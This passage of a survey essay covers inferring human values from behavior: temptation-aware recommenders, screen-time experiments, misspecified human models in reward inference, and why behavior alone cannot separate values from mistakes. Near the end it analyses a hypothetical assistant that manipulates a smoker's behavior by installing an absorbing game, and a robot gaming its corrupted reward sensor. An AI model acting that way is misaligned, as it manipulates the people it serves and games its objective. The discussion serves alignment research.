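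Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to learn which situation a platform is in. If satisfaction rises and then falls as visits get longer, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform could also ask users how much time they had wanted to spend. In the example with p = 0.8, users watch four more items than they wanted. But minimizing regret would be a poor goal, because people who never visit also have no regret.

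### Comparing clicks with ratings

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, designed a recommender around this conflict. Each item has an *enrichment* u, which is what the user really wants from it, and a *temptation* v. Users choose what to watch by a weighted average of the two, then rate what they have watched with different weights. The central assumption is that enrichment has more weight in ratings than in choices, because rating takes more reflection.

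In this made-up example, enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

The user picks the cat video and gives the documentary the highest rating. With both scores and the weights, an observer could solve two equations for u and v. In practice, the observer doesn't know the weights and sees only which item the user picked, so the method estimates u, v and the weights together by finding the values that best fit all the clicks and ratings. The data do not determine which of the two hidden numbers should be called "enrichment". If people rated on impulse and chose with care, the same calculation would give each number the wrong label.

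Recommending the most enriching item is often a mistake. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from a DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The best recommendation depends on what the user would do instead. If the alternative is scrolling through bad news, with an enrichment of 1 and a choice score of 4, a user offered the documentary keeps scrolling and gets 1, while a user offered the science show watches it and gets 5. Adding the cat video to the list lowers the user's enrichment to 2, because the user picks the cat video. If the alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a choice score of 3, the platform should offer only the documentary, because the user will ignore it and revise.

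Anwar and colleagues proved that a platform does best by always recommending the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what the user would get from the alternative if they turn the item down. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative is available at that moment.

In tests on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, the method gave users more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. When the alternatives off the platform were worse than the items on it, recommending by clicks beat recommending by ratings, because it at least kept people on the platform.

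The method also did best on data from MovieLens, a site where people rate films. The dataset has 32 million ratings but no clicks, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the clicks. They assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, fitted their model to the resulting data, and then tested the recommenders on simulated viewers who behaved as the fitted model predicted. The test therefore shows only that the method would help if people behave as the model describes.

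Some evidence from real users supports this. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of an online DVD service that found differences between the films people put on their lists and the order in which they watched them. They also cite an experiment on Twitter in which people were more satisfied with political tweets chosen by their stated preferences than with those chosen by the platform's engagement-based ranking. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) extends the use of stated preferences with a method for controlling recommendations in ordinary language. Making such a request before opening the app is similar to choosing a menu in the morning.

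### Return visits as a sign of value

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the decision to visit at all belongs to the user's reflective side. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, therefore proposed inferring utility from how often people come back. They assume that every visit raises the chance of another in two ways, one driven by moreishness and the other by utility. The rate of return at a given moment is

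base rate + Σ [m β₁ exp(−β₁t) + w β₂ exp(−β₂t)]

The sum runs over past visits, and t is the time since each one. For each visit, m depends on how moreish the content was, and w on how useful it was. Because β₁ is larger than β₂, the effect of moreishness fades faster. In the simulations, β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so after one unit of time the effect of moreishness had fallen to 2% of its starting level and the effect of usefulness to 37%.

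Agarwal and colleagues proved that enough data on visits would determine both effects if they fade at different speeds and the content is varied enough. The proof also assumes that what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before. Many real recommenders would violate this assumption because they keep adapting to each user's activity.

In the simulations, recommending by estimated utility gave users the highest utility possible. Recommending by utility and moreishness combined gave them only about half as much when the two conflicted even slightly. The method could not distinguish the effects of utility and moreishness when both faded equally fast. It also needed a lot of data. One experiment used about a million visits by one simulated user, which would take a real person 280 years at ten visits a day. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling the records of similar users.

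A more basic problem is that a lasting effect does not always indicate value. Smokers return to cigarettes for decades, and this method would count a slow-fading urge to smoke as utility. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, and they expect return visits to be more informative than engagement on average.

### An experiment with screen time

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured habit and self-control in real users. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

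A randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Past use therefore affects later use for weeks, regardless of how valuable the use was, which makes it harder to treat return visits as a sign of utility.

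Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most people could not immediately override them. Setting a limit is a choice of menu in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense. Limits were optional, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the end of the experiment. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and participants gave up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature.

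The researchers then fitted a model in which self-control problems increase use today and habit carries some of that increase into the future. Using this model, they attributed 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. Less than half of those 48 minutes comes directly from the effect of the limits. The rest depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade, although they report that most alternative assumptions give a larger figure. The participants were also volunteers, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideal use.

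In an update, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) uses a model to estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A platform that assumed the average for everyone would misjudge both groups.

The update also covers the first social media addiction case to reach trial, in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026 and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues argue that courts and regulators need to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. They define a feature as addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. This is the same test as asking whether the diner would have the cake removed, and the time people spend using a feature does not show whether they would choose to remove it.

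A limit that people cannot lift may also block uses they would endorse, such as answering an urgent message. In the 2020 experiment, some participants could extend a limit immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Allcott and colleagues are now using these differences to study which delay works best. If temptation fades quickly, someone who must wait two minutes may decide much as they would have in advance.

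### What a wish for limits can show

All of this evidence relies on people accepting limits because they expect temptation, but they may have other reasons. Carrera and colleagues, who ran the gym experiment, found that people may sign up for commitments out of confusion or to please the researchers, as Allcott and colleagues acknowledge. If people choose with Boltzmann noise, half of those who have no use for a free limit would accept it.

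Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept setting limits for twelve weeks, while the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. Participants who used the limits also tended to show other signs of trouble with self-control, and how much participants valued being paid to cut down implied an even larger problem. Confusion is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect. This evidence does less to rule out a wish to please, since the surveys kept encouraging people to set limits at the level they had called ideal.

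It is also uncertain whether the limits made people better off. Allcott and colleagues report that the payments raised a measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, without a clear change in happiness or life satisfaction. The effect of the limits was about half as large and not statistically significant.

People who refuse to limit their future choices may still be tempted, and naivety is not the only reason they refuse. Kopylov and Noor (2016), in *Commitments and Weak Resolve*, model people who temporarily doubt their goals, turn down a commitment while in doubt, and later give in. Stovall (2013), in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, models someone who expects to be tempted but does not yet know what will be best, and so wants to delay committing. An observer who offered this person a commitment too early could wrongly conclude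 that they didn't need one.

Social pressure can make people want limits even when they have no trouble with self-control. Suppose the diner thinks cake is the better lunch, but her friends are dieting and would disapprove. She might ask the waiter to take the cake away, and an observer using Gul and Pesendorfer's formula would mistake her embarrassment for a judgment that salad is better. People may also wish that a social network did not exist because they miss out if they stay off it while their friends are there. Limiting only their own use would not solve that problem, so asking whether they want a limit for themselves or for everyone would help separate social pressure from trouble with self-control. Asking the diner again when she is eating alone would help in her case.

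## What happens when the model of human error is wrong

An observer who mistakes the diner's embarrassment for temptation corrects for the wrong failing. Every model described so far allows this mistake, because each assumes a particular bias, such as a discount curve, a false belief or a cost of self-control. Real people have a mixture of biases, and psychologists have probably not discovered all of them, so any assumed planner will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate planner is enough to infer mostly accurate rewards. They think the problem may be manageable if it is, but practically insurmountable if a slight error in the planner can cause a large error in the rewards.

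### Biases as edits to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the cost of a wrong planner by simulation. A test on real people would require knowing what they truly value, and the researchers could only find that out by assuming a planner. They started from the *Bellman equation*, which describes perfect planning:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

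V(s) is the value of being in state s. For each action a, the sum gives the average, over possible next states s′, of the reward r for this step plus the discounted value of s′. A perfect planner takes the action with the highest average. To find V, a computer starts with a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side until the values stop changing.

Chan and colleagues created eight biased planners, each by changing one part of the equation. They made a short-sighted planner by applying the right-hand side only h times, so that rewards more than h steps away are ignored. They made an optimistic planner by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × the value of that outcome) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With ω = 3.16, this planner treats an even chance of gaining 1 or nothing as a 96% chance of gaining 1. They made a loss-averse planner by replacing each gain r with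 log(1 + r) and each loss with −c log(1 + |r|). With c = 2, a gain of 10 counts as 2.4 and a loss of 10 as −4.8.

They ran these planners on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, and each reward had four possible values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with one of these reward functions acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and an observer used Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from the person's behavior. The observer's score was the *log loss*, −ln of the probability the observer ended up giving to the true reward function. An observer who is certain of the true reward function scores 0, while one who learns nothing gives each candidate a probability of 1/64 and scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

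### Worse than no inference at all

Chan and colleagues compared an observer who knew the person's bias with one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption made the inference worse by far more than the biases themselves did. It could leave the observer with a higher log loss than the starting probabilities had, so the observer would have done better to ignore the behavior.

Ignoring evidence can be better than interpreting it with the wrong planner, which makes the observer confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose an observer begins with even odds on whether the smoker values smoking one unit more than abstaining or one unit less. With β = 1, each evening of smoking multiplies the odds that the smoker prefers smoking by e, or about 2.7, and each evening of abstaining divides them by the same amount. After 90 evenings of smoking and 10 of abstaining, the odds are e^80 to 1, a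 number with 35 digits. If the smoker actually values abstaining more, the observer is now nearly certain of the wrong answer, whereas ignoring the evidence would have left the odds even.

In one example, a short-sighted person on a small grid walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too many steps away for them to consider. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

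In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who modeled a short-sighted person as having a low discount factor when the person really had a fixed horizon, or the reverse. This is encouraging for the models of hyperbolic discounting, because their k is uncertain and their curve may not be quite right.

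### What a short-sighted driver reveals

For every bias except loss aversion, Chan and colleagues found at least one setting at which an observer who knew the bias learned more from a biased planner than from a perfectly rational one. They had expected perfectly rational behavior to be the most informative. After 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 was the most informative.

For example, a simulated driver wants to merge into a lane where two slower cars are traveling, but also to keep up speed. The observer knows everything except how much the driver cares about speed, which has four possible values. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars however much speed matters. A driver who plans three steps ahead does the same if speed matters little, but swings off the road to overtake the car in front if it matters enough.

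With the seven-step driver, the log loss was 1.383. An observer who considered all four candidates equally likely would score ln 4, or 1.386, so the observer learned almost nothing. With the three-step driver, the log loss was 0.690, about what an observer would score after narrowing four candidates down to two. A second method, which produces a single best estimate of the rewards, showed a similar pattern, although Chan and colleagues started its search at the true answer to keep it from getting stuck.

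They also give an example with a single choice. Suppose one action is worth θ, which could be 1, 2 or 3, and the other is worth 0. A perfect chooser always takes the first action, so the observer learns only that θ is positive. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on θ, so with enough data the observer can work out θ from how often the chooser makes a mistake. Similarly, a hyperbolic discounter's change of mind can help an observer separate the effort of exercise from its benefit.

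The advantage over perfect rationality depends on a precise model of the bias, which the simulated observer had but a real one would not have. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that the observer knows the bias in advance. That might work for teaching a robot, but it doesn't help an observer infer what the smoker values.

### When a small error in the planner stays small

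Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether the error in the inferred rewards shrinks as the assumed planner gets closer to the real one. Their first theorem shows that it may not when actions vary continuously, like the setting on a dial. For any data and any limit on the distance between the two planners, however small, some bias within that limit would make the squared error in the rewards exceed half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

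A made-up example with a thermostat shows how this can happen. A hotel guest sets the temperature to 25.0 degrees, and the observer concludes that the guest likes warmth. But suppose that guests who like the cold are strangely drawn to settings very close to 25.0. The observer's planner is still almost exactly right across the whole dial, because their behavior differs from its predictions only in that narrow range. The guest's setting, which is the only observation, falls in that range, so the observer gets the guest's preference backward.

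Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions in the data. Their second theorem rules them out by assumption and gives a bound:

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It compares what the person does with what the assumed planner predicts for the true reward function, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action curves as the rewards change. The bound is linear in D, so halving D halves the largest possible squared error.

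The theorem requires a single reward function to fit the data best. It also requires *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample on a nine-square grid, where going up is best if a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

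The theorem's bound on the error depends heavily on c. Suppose a smoker values smoking 1.4 units more than abstaining, so that a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 predicts smoking on 80% of evenings, but a constant push from habit raises the rate to 90%. D is then about 0.037, and the observer infers a gap of 2.2 units, an error of 0.8. If the observer already knew that the gap was between 1.4 and 2.2, the bound would be about 1.3. If the gap could be anywhere from −5 to 5, c would be much smaller, because choice probabilities near 0 or 1 barely change with the rewards, and the bound would be 5.

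Hong and colleagues also derived limits on D for particular biases. For a wrong discount factor, the limit is proportional to the size of the mistake, but it can be very high even for a small mistake. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit is 200, thousands of times the smoker's 0.037. These results show that better models eventually help, but not that any current model is good enough.

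Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring than the bounds. In simulations of people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control, or were still learning the task, small errors in the assumed planner came with small errors in the inferred rewards. They then collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, the game that Reddy and colleagues used, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching landing pads off to one side. The observer had to infer the pad's position, and its estimate steadily improved as they moved the assumed planner step by step from near-perfect play toward the imitation.

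This is the best evidence here from real behavior, but the task was easy because the unknown reward was a single number and every step moved the planner directly toward the players' actual behavior. A researcher who adds hyperbolic discounting to a model of smokers can't be sure that the change brings the model closer to how smokers actually behave.

### Discount factors and slippery floors

In a paper before the one on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong an observer with unlimited data can be about a person's behavior and still draw correct conclusions from it. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still identify the best actions if the person follows any rule that takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. To rank all policies correctly, this observer can be wrong only about β. An observer who assumes perfect optimality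 needs that assumption to be exactly right.

The tolerance for a wrong β is consistent with the example of the smoker's hundred evenings, where changing β rescaled the estimated gap without reversing it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact to show that rewards learned with a wrong noise level can still work in new environments. Its guarantee also covers people who are slightly mistaken about the goal, provided that some reward function close to the true one explains what they do. Neither result covers a weak-willed smoker, because the smoker usually takes the worse action, and that behavior fits a reward function with the opposite preference.

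Skalse and Abate also proved that none of the standard planners can tolerate a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what actions lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct answer, contrary to what they had presumed in the earlier work. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. A distance of 0.5 means that they are roughly unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor, Skalse and Abate could not guarantee a distance below 0.5.

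The cause is the same kind of loan that hides a hyperbolic discounter's rewards. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.90 can take a detour for a reward of 1 now and nothing later, or skip it for 0. The observer assumes a factor of 0.91. Under that assumption, rewards of −181 now and +200 one step later explain the person's choices perfectly, because −181 + 0.91 × 200 = 1. But at the person's real discount factor, these rewards make the detour worth −181 + 0.90 × 200 = −1, so skipping it would be better.

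A similar problem arises when the observer is wrong about the environment. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid, where someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move right, up and right, or down and right. One person might get a reward of 1 for any move to the right. Another might get −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average to both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. If leftward moves have the same values with the signs reversed, the two people behave identically on the slippery grid. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first person would still go right, but the second would go left, because moving straight left is worth 1 to them.

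Their most general result is that small differences in behavior can hide large differences in preference under any planner whose output varies smoothly with the rewards, including Boltzmann rationality. Someone who very slightly prefers tea and someone who very slightly prefers coffee behave almost identically, even though they have opposite preferences. Ignoring people with weak preferences doesn't remove the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out and affect no choice.

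### Options the person never considered

An observer can model the person's planner correctly and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that has more peanuts but dull packaging. An observer who assumes that the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

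This is similar to the case of the driver who overlooks ice. Freedman and colleagues also asked which mistakes about a person's options do the most harm. In their worst case, the observer includes good options that the person didn't have and leaves out bad ones that the person rejected. The person's choice can then look like the worst one available, and the observer infers the opposite of the truth.

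Suppose the shopper dislikes spending, at −1 unit per dollar, and notices only a $5 packet and a $9 gift tin. The observer compares this with the possibility that the shopper likes spending, at +1 unit per dollar. With β = 1, buying the $5 packet has these probabilities:

| Options the observer assumes | If the shopper dislikes spending | If the shopper likes spending | What the purchase suggests |
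|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $9 (correct) | 0.982 | 0.018 | Dislikes spending, 55 to 1 |
| $2, $3, $5 | 0.035 | 0.844 | Likes spending, 24 to 1 |
| $2, $3, $5, $9 | 0.035 | 0.018 | Dislikes spending, 2 to 1 |

In the last row, the observer still wrongly assumes that the shopper saw the cheap packets, but adding the gift tin is enough to shift the inference in the right direction. Freedman and colleagues similarly recommend assuming too many options rather than too few.

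The experiments tested this on four simulated grids with patches of lava. Regret was measured against what the observer would have achieved by knowing the person's real options. It averaged 0.228 when the person lacked the best option and the observer assumed too many options, and 2.059 when the observer also left out some of the person's options. The median was 0 in both cases, so the 2.059 average comes from a few large failures, the worst with a regret of 24.7. Some mistakes about the person's options helped by making the observer more confident in the truth. The experiments mostly used randomly chosen options, so these averages may not reflect the options that real people overlook.

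### Why the results point in different directions

Hong and colleagues conclude that reward learning improves as models of people improve, while Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in those models can ruin it. Both sets of theorems can hold because they assume different things about which reward functions are possible and what counts as a large error.

Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits best, which excludes the loan example. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues never establish when strong log-concavity should hold. They also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing which actions are best, while two reward functions that slightly favor tea and slightly favor coffee have similar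 numbers but lead to opposite choices. Hong and colleagues partly concede this point. They measured rewards instead of performance because in some environments even a small difference between reward functions would produce very different behavior.

Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over every possible reward function. In the detour example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor reverses the recommendation only if there is a reward of 200, and an error of 0.001 would need a reward of about 2,000. An observer who knows that no reward exceeds 10 could rule out both. The experiments by Chan and by Hong had limits of this kind, since Chan's allowed 64 reward functions and Hong's varied a single number. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one is still included.

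So a slightly wrong planner is probably tolerable when the observer already knows a lot about what people could plausibly want, but dangerous when almost any reward function is possible. A planner that ignores weakness of will can be more than slightly wrong. For the smoker who values abstaining one unit more than smoking, a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 predicts smoking on 27% of evenings. The actual rate is 90%, which gives a D of about 0.89, some 24 times its value in the habit example. The observer can't detect this error, because calculating D requires knowing the true reward function.

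### Varying the assumed rationality

A wrong β is harmless in these theorems only if the same β applies to every choice. Letting β vary between choices can change which option the observer thinks people prefer. Horter and colleagues let it vary to reduce the effect of cognitive biases on language models that learn from human comparisons.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on such answers will learn to score the wrong answer higher.

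Horter and colleagues have a second language model estimate the probability D_f that each human answer reflects a bias. (This has no connection with the divergence D.) They then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D_f)))

θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with D_f = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and an answer with D_f = 0.8 gets 0.05. If three people give the biased answer and one gives the correct one, the β values for the biased answers add up to only 0.15, against 0.95 for the correct answer, so the reward model learns to prefer the correct answer. β depends on the answer a person chose rather than on the question, so someone who gets the Linda problem right keeps full influence.

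The varying-β method was tested on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated human answers that favored the biased option three to one. On the larger set, the language model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time after training with a varying β, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.8% after training with a fixed β. The method still reached 53.5% when biased answers outnumbered correct ones five to one. On the smaller set it reached 49.2%, compared with 9 to 10% for a fixed β. That was 8.3 points higher than the untrained model, but the gain was not statistically significant because the set had only 21 questions.

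The results depended heavily on whether the second model could recognize the bias. For the 21 types of bias that it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it identified at close to chance, the gain was at most one point. The human answers were also simulated, so the study does not show how well the method would work with real people, whose mistakes are less regular.

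Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. They say they do this only where decades of experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Their test questions also have correct answers against which to check the result. The method could reverse the smoker's inferred preference if it made β more than nine times lower on the ninety evenings of smoking than on the ten of abstaining, but whoever chose those numbers would already have decided that smoking was the mistake.

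## Why behavior alone cannot separate values from errors

An observer who gives less weight to the ninety evenings of smoking has already decided that smoking was the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether an observer could instead learn from behavior alone which choices are mistakes. To make the task as easy as possible, they assumed that the observer knows the person's complete policy and exactly how the environment works. This observer can already predict everything the person will do, so watching for longer would add nothing. The observer only has to find the planner and the reward function behind the policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *decomposing* it.

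### Any reward function fits any behavior

Their Theorem 1 has two parts. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. And for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second part follows from the definition of a planner being able to produce a policy.

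Behavior therefore rules out no reward functions. Someone who smokes every day might value cigarettes, good health or something unrelated to smoking, such as rainfall, because for each of these values some planner would produce daily smoking. Behavior does rule out some planners, such as one that never produces smoking under any reward function.

The theorem also explains why Bayes' rule could not do the work alone in the earlier calculations. To find out how likely a reward function makes the observed policy, an observer has to average over planners:

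P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

This quantity is undefined without starting probabilities for the planners, P(p). Evans and colleagues supplied such probabilities by allowing only a few types of agent, and they could not have inferred them from any behavior.

### Five explanations of one smoker

Suppose a smoker is only ever at home or visiting a hospital ward. The smoker always smokes at home and never on the ward. Each row of the table pairs a planner with a reward function, and all five pairs produce exactly this behavior.

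| | How the planner picks an action | Smoke at home | Abstain at home | Smoke on ward | Abstain on ward | What the rewards recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | Highest reward, after adding 0.8 to smoking | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Never smoking |
| Indifferent | Smoke at home and abstain on the ward, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | Highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Smoking only at home |
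| Anti-greedy | Lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Smoking only on the ward |
| Reversed | Lowest reward, after subtracting 0.8 from smoking | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | Smoking in both places |

The first row is a sensible explanation of the kind temptation models give. The smoker would rather abstain everywhere but feels an urge to smoke worth 0.8. That is more than the value of abstaining at home (0.5) but less than its value on the ward (1), so the smoker smokes only at home.

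The next three rows are the *degenerate* pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct, in which either the planner or the reward function encodes the whole policy by itself. The indifferent planner does this, so the reward function can be zero everywhere. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever the smoker does. The anti-greedy pair flips both signs, so the smoker hates whatever they do and always picks the action they hate most.

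The last row negates both the planner and the reward in the sensible pair. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that flips the sign of every reward and then applies p. The two flips cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R). Any explanation of a person's behavior therefore has a counterpart that fits equally well but assigns the person the opposite values.

This smoker has only four possible policies, and for each one the table includes a reward function under which it is best. Even an assistant that knew the smoker's behavior perfectly would have no reason to prefer hiding the cigarettes to bringing some to the hospital.

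Degenerate pairs also exist for noisy behavior. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always fit choices perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. For the person who smokes on 90 evenings in 100, the rewards are ln 0.9, or about −0.1, for smoking and ln 0.1, or about −2.3, for abstaining. The difference is 2.2, the same gap that Boltzmann rationality produced from the hundred evenings, so that estimate described how often the person smoked, in units of reward.

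Reversed values can look natural when beliefs are uncertain. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player with a full house must call or fold against an opponent who is betting confidently. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers. If she calls, she may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning hand. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives. Seeing what she does when she knows his cards would normally reveal her motive, but only to an observer who assumes that she is trying to get what she wants.

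### The cost of acting on a guess

An assistant that has to act for the smoker must still choose some policy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly this could go by *regret*, the value lost by the true reward function:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

V*(R) is the best total that any policy could achieve under R, and V(π, R) is the total that π achieves. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible:

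max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. One example is a house robot that gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. For the reward function R with the widest gap between its best possible total, M, and its worst, m, a policy that achieves V has regret M − V. Under −R, the best possible total is −m and the same policy achieves −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

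In a made-up example, the assistant decides for 100 evenings whether the smoker will smoke. Each evening is worth 1 if it goes the way the smoker values and −1 if it doesn't. The best total is 100 and the worst is −100, so the largest possible regret is 200. An assistant that guesses and sticks to its guess has a regret of 0 or 200. Allowing cigarettes on half of the evenings gives a regret of 100 whether the smoker values smoking or abstaining, and no policy can guarantee less. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example of an agent that moves between two states without knowing which one carries the reward. The agent can do no better than alternate, so it loses half of the attainable value.

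This is a worst case over every possible reward function. An assistant that can rule out some of them, or give them low probability, may do far better in expectation. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because a signal that can be wrong in any way has no connection with the true reward. Behavior likewise has no connection with the true reward if the planner can be anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a further danger if the assistant can change how the person behaves. Suppose an ordinary evening is worth 0.30 to the smoker, and the assistant could install a phone game so absorbing that the smoker would play it every night. A night of playing is worth 0.28 by the smoker's original values, but the assistant gives a 5% probability to an account in which playing is what the smoker truly wants in that situation and is worth 1. Installing the game then has an expected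 value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.28, or about 0.32. This is more than 0.30, so the assistant installs it. Watching the smoker play will not lower the 5%, because both accounts predict that the smoker will play. Because the assistant can choose among many ways to change the smoker's behavior, it will tend to find one that would be a large gain if some improbable account were true.

### Why more situations do not help

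Researchers had long known that many reward functions can fit the same policy, even if the person is perfectly rational. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divide this ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity concerns only the scale and zero point of the rewards and is harmless. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because the observer has seen too few situations, but can be removed.

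They give the example of an agent in a maze that always walks to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about square y, which it passes on the way. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the experimenter learns that the agent values y and roughly how much.

Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely needs very few experiments. The first experiments find the best state through a knockout tournament. In each round, the experimenter pairs the remaining states and lets the agent stay in one or move to the other, which halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is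 nearly indifferent. With 1,000 states, finding every reward to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 would take about 27 experiments.

Random error doesn't prevent an observer from inferring rewards from behavior, provided the observer knows the error's form. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), by Cao and colleagues, proves that a Boltzmann-type agent's behavior in two suitably different environments, or under two discount rates, determines its rewards up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out exactly when two or three environments are enough, and notes that no observation of behavior can remove the constant.

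All of these results assume that the observer knows the planner. In the tournament, the experimenter assumes that the agent picks the better state. An agent with the opposite rewards and an anti-rational planner would make all the same picks. After 27 experiments, the experimenter would have ranked that agent's values precisely but in reverse order, without encountering any contradiction.

Amin and Singh had already found one of the degenerate pairs. A reward function with the same value everywhere fits any behavior in any number of experiments, because an agent that doesn't care what happens may do anything. They therefore required their method to succeed only for agents that care about something. Armstrong and Mindermann present irrationality as a third source of ambiguity, worse than the other two because new environments need not reduce it. Each new situation adds two columns to the smoker's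 table, and all five rows can be extended to fit.

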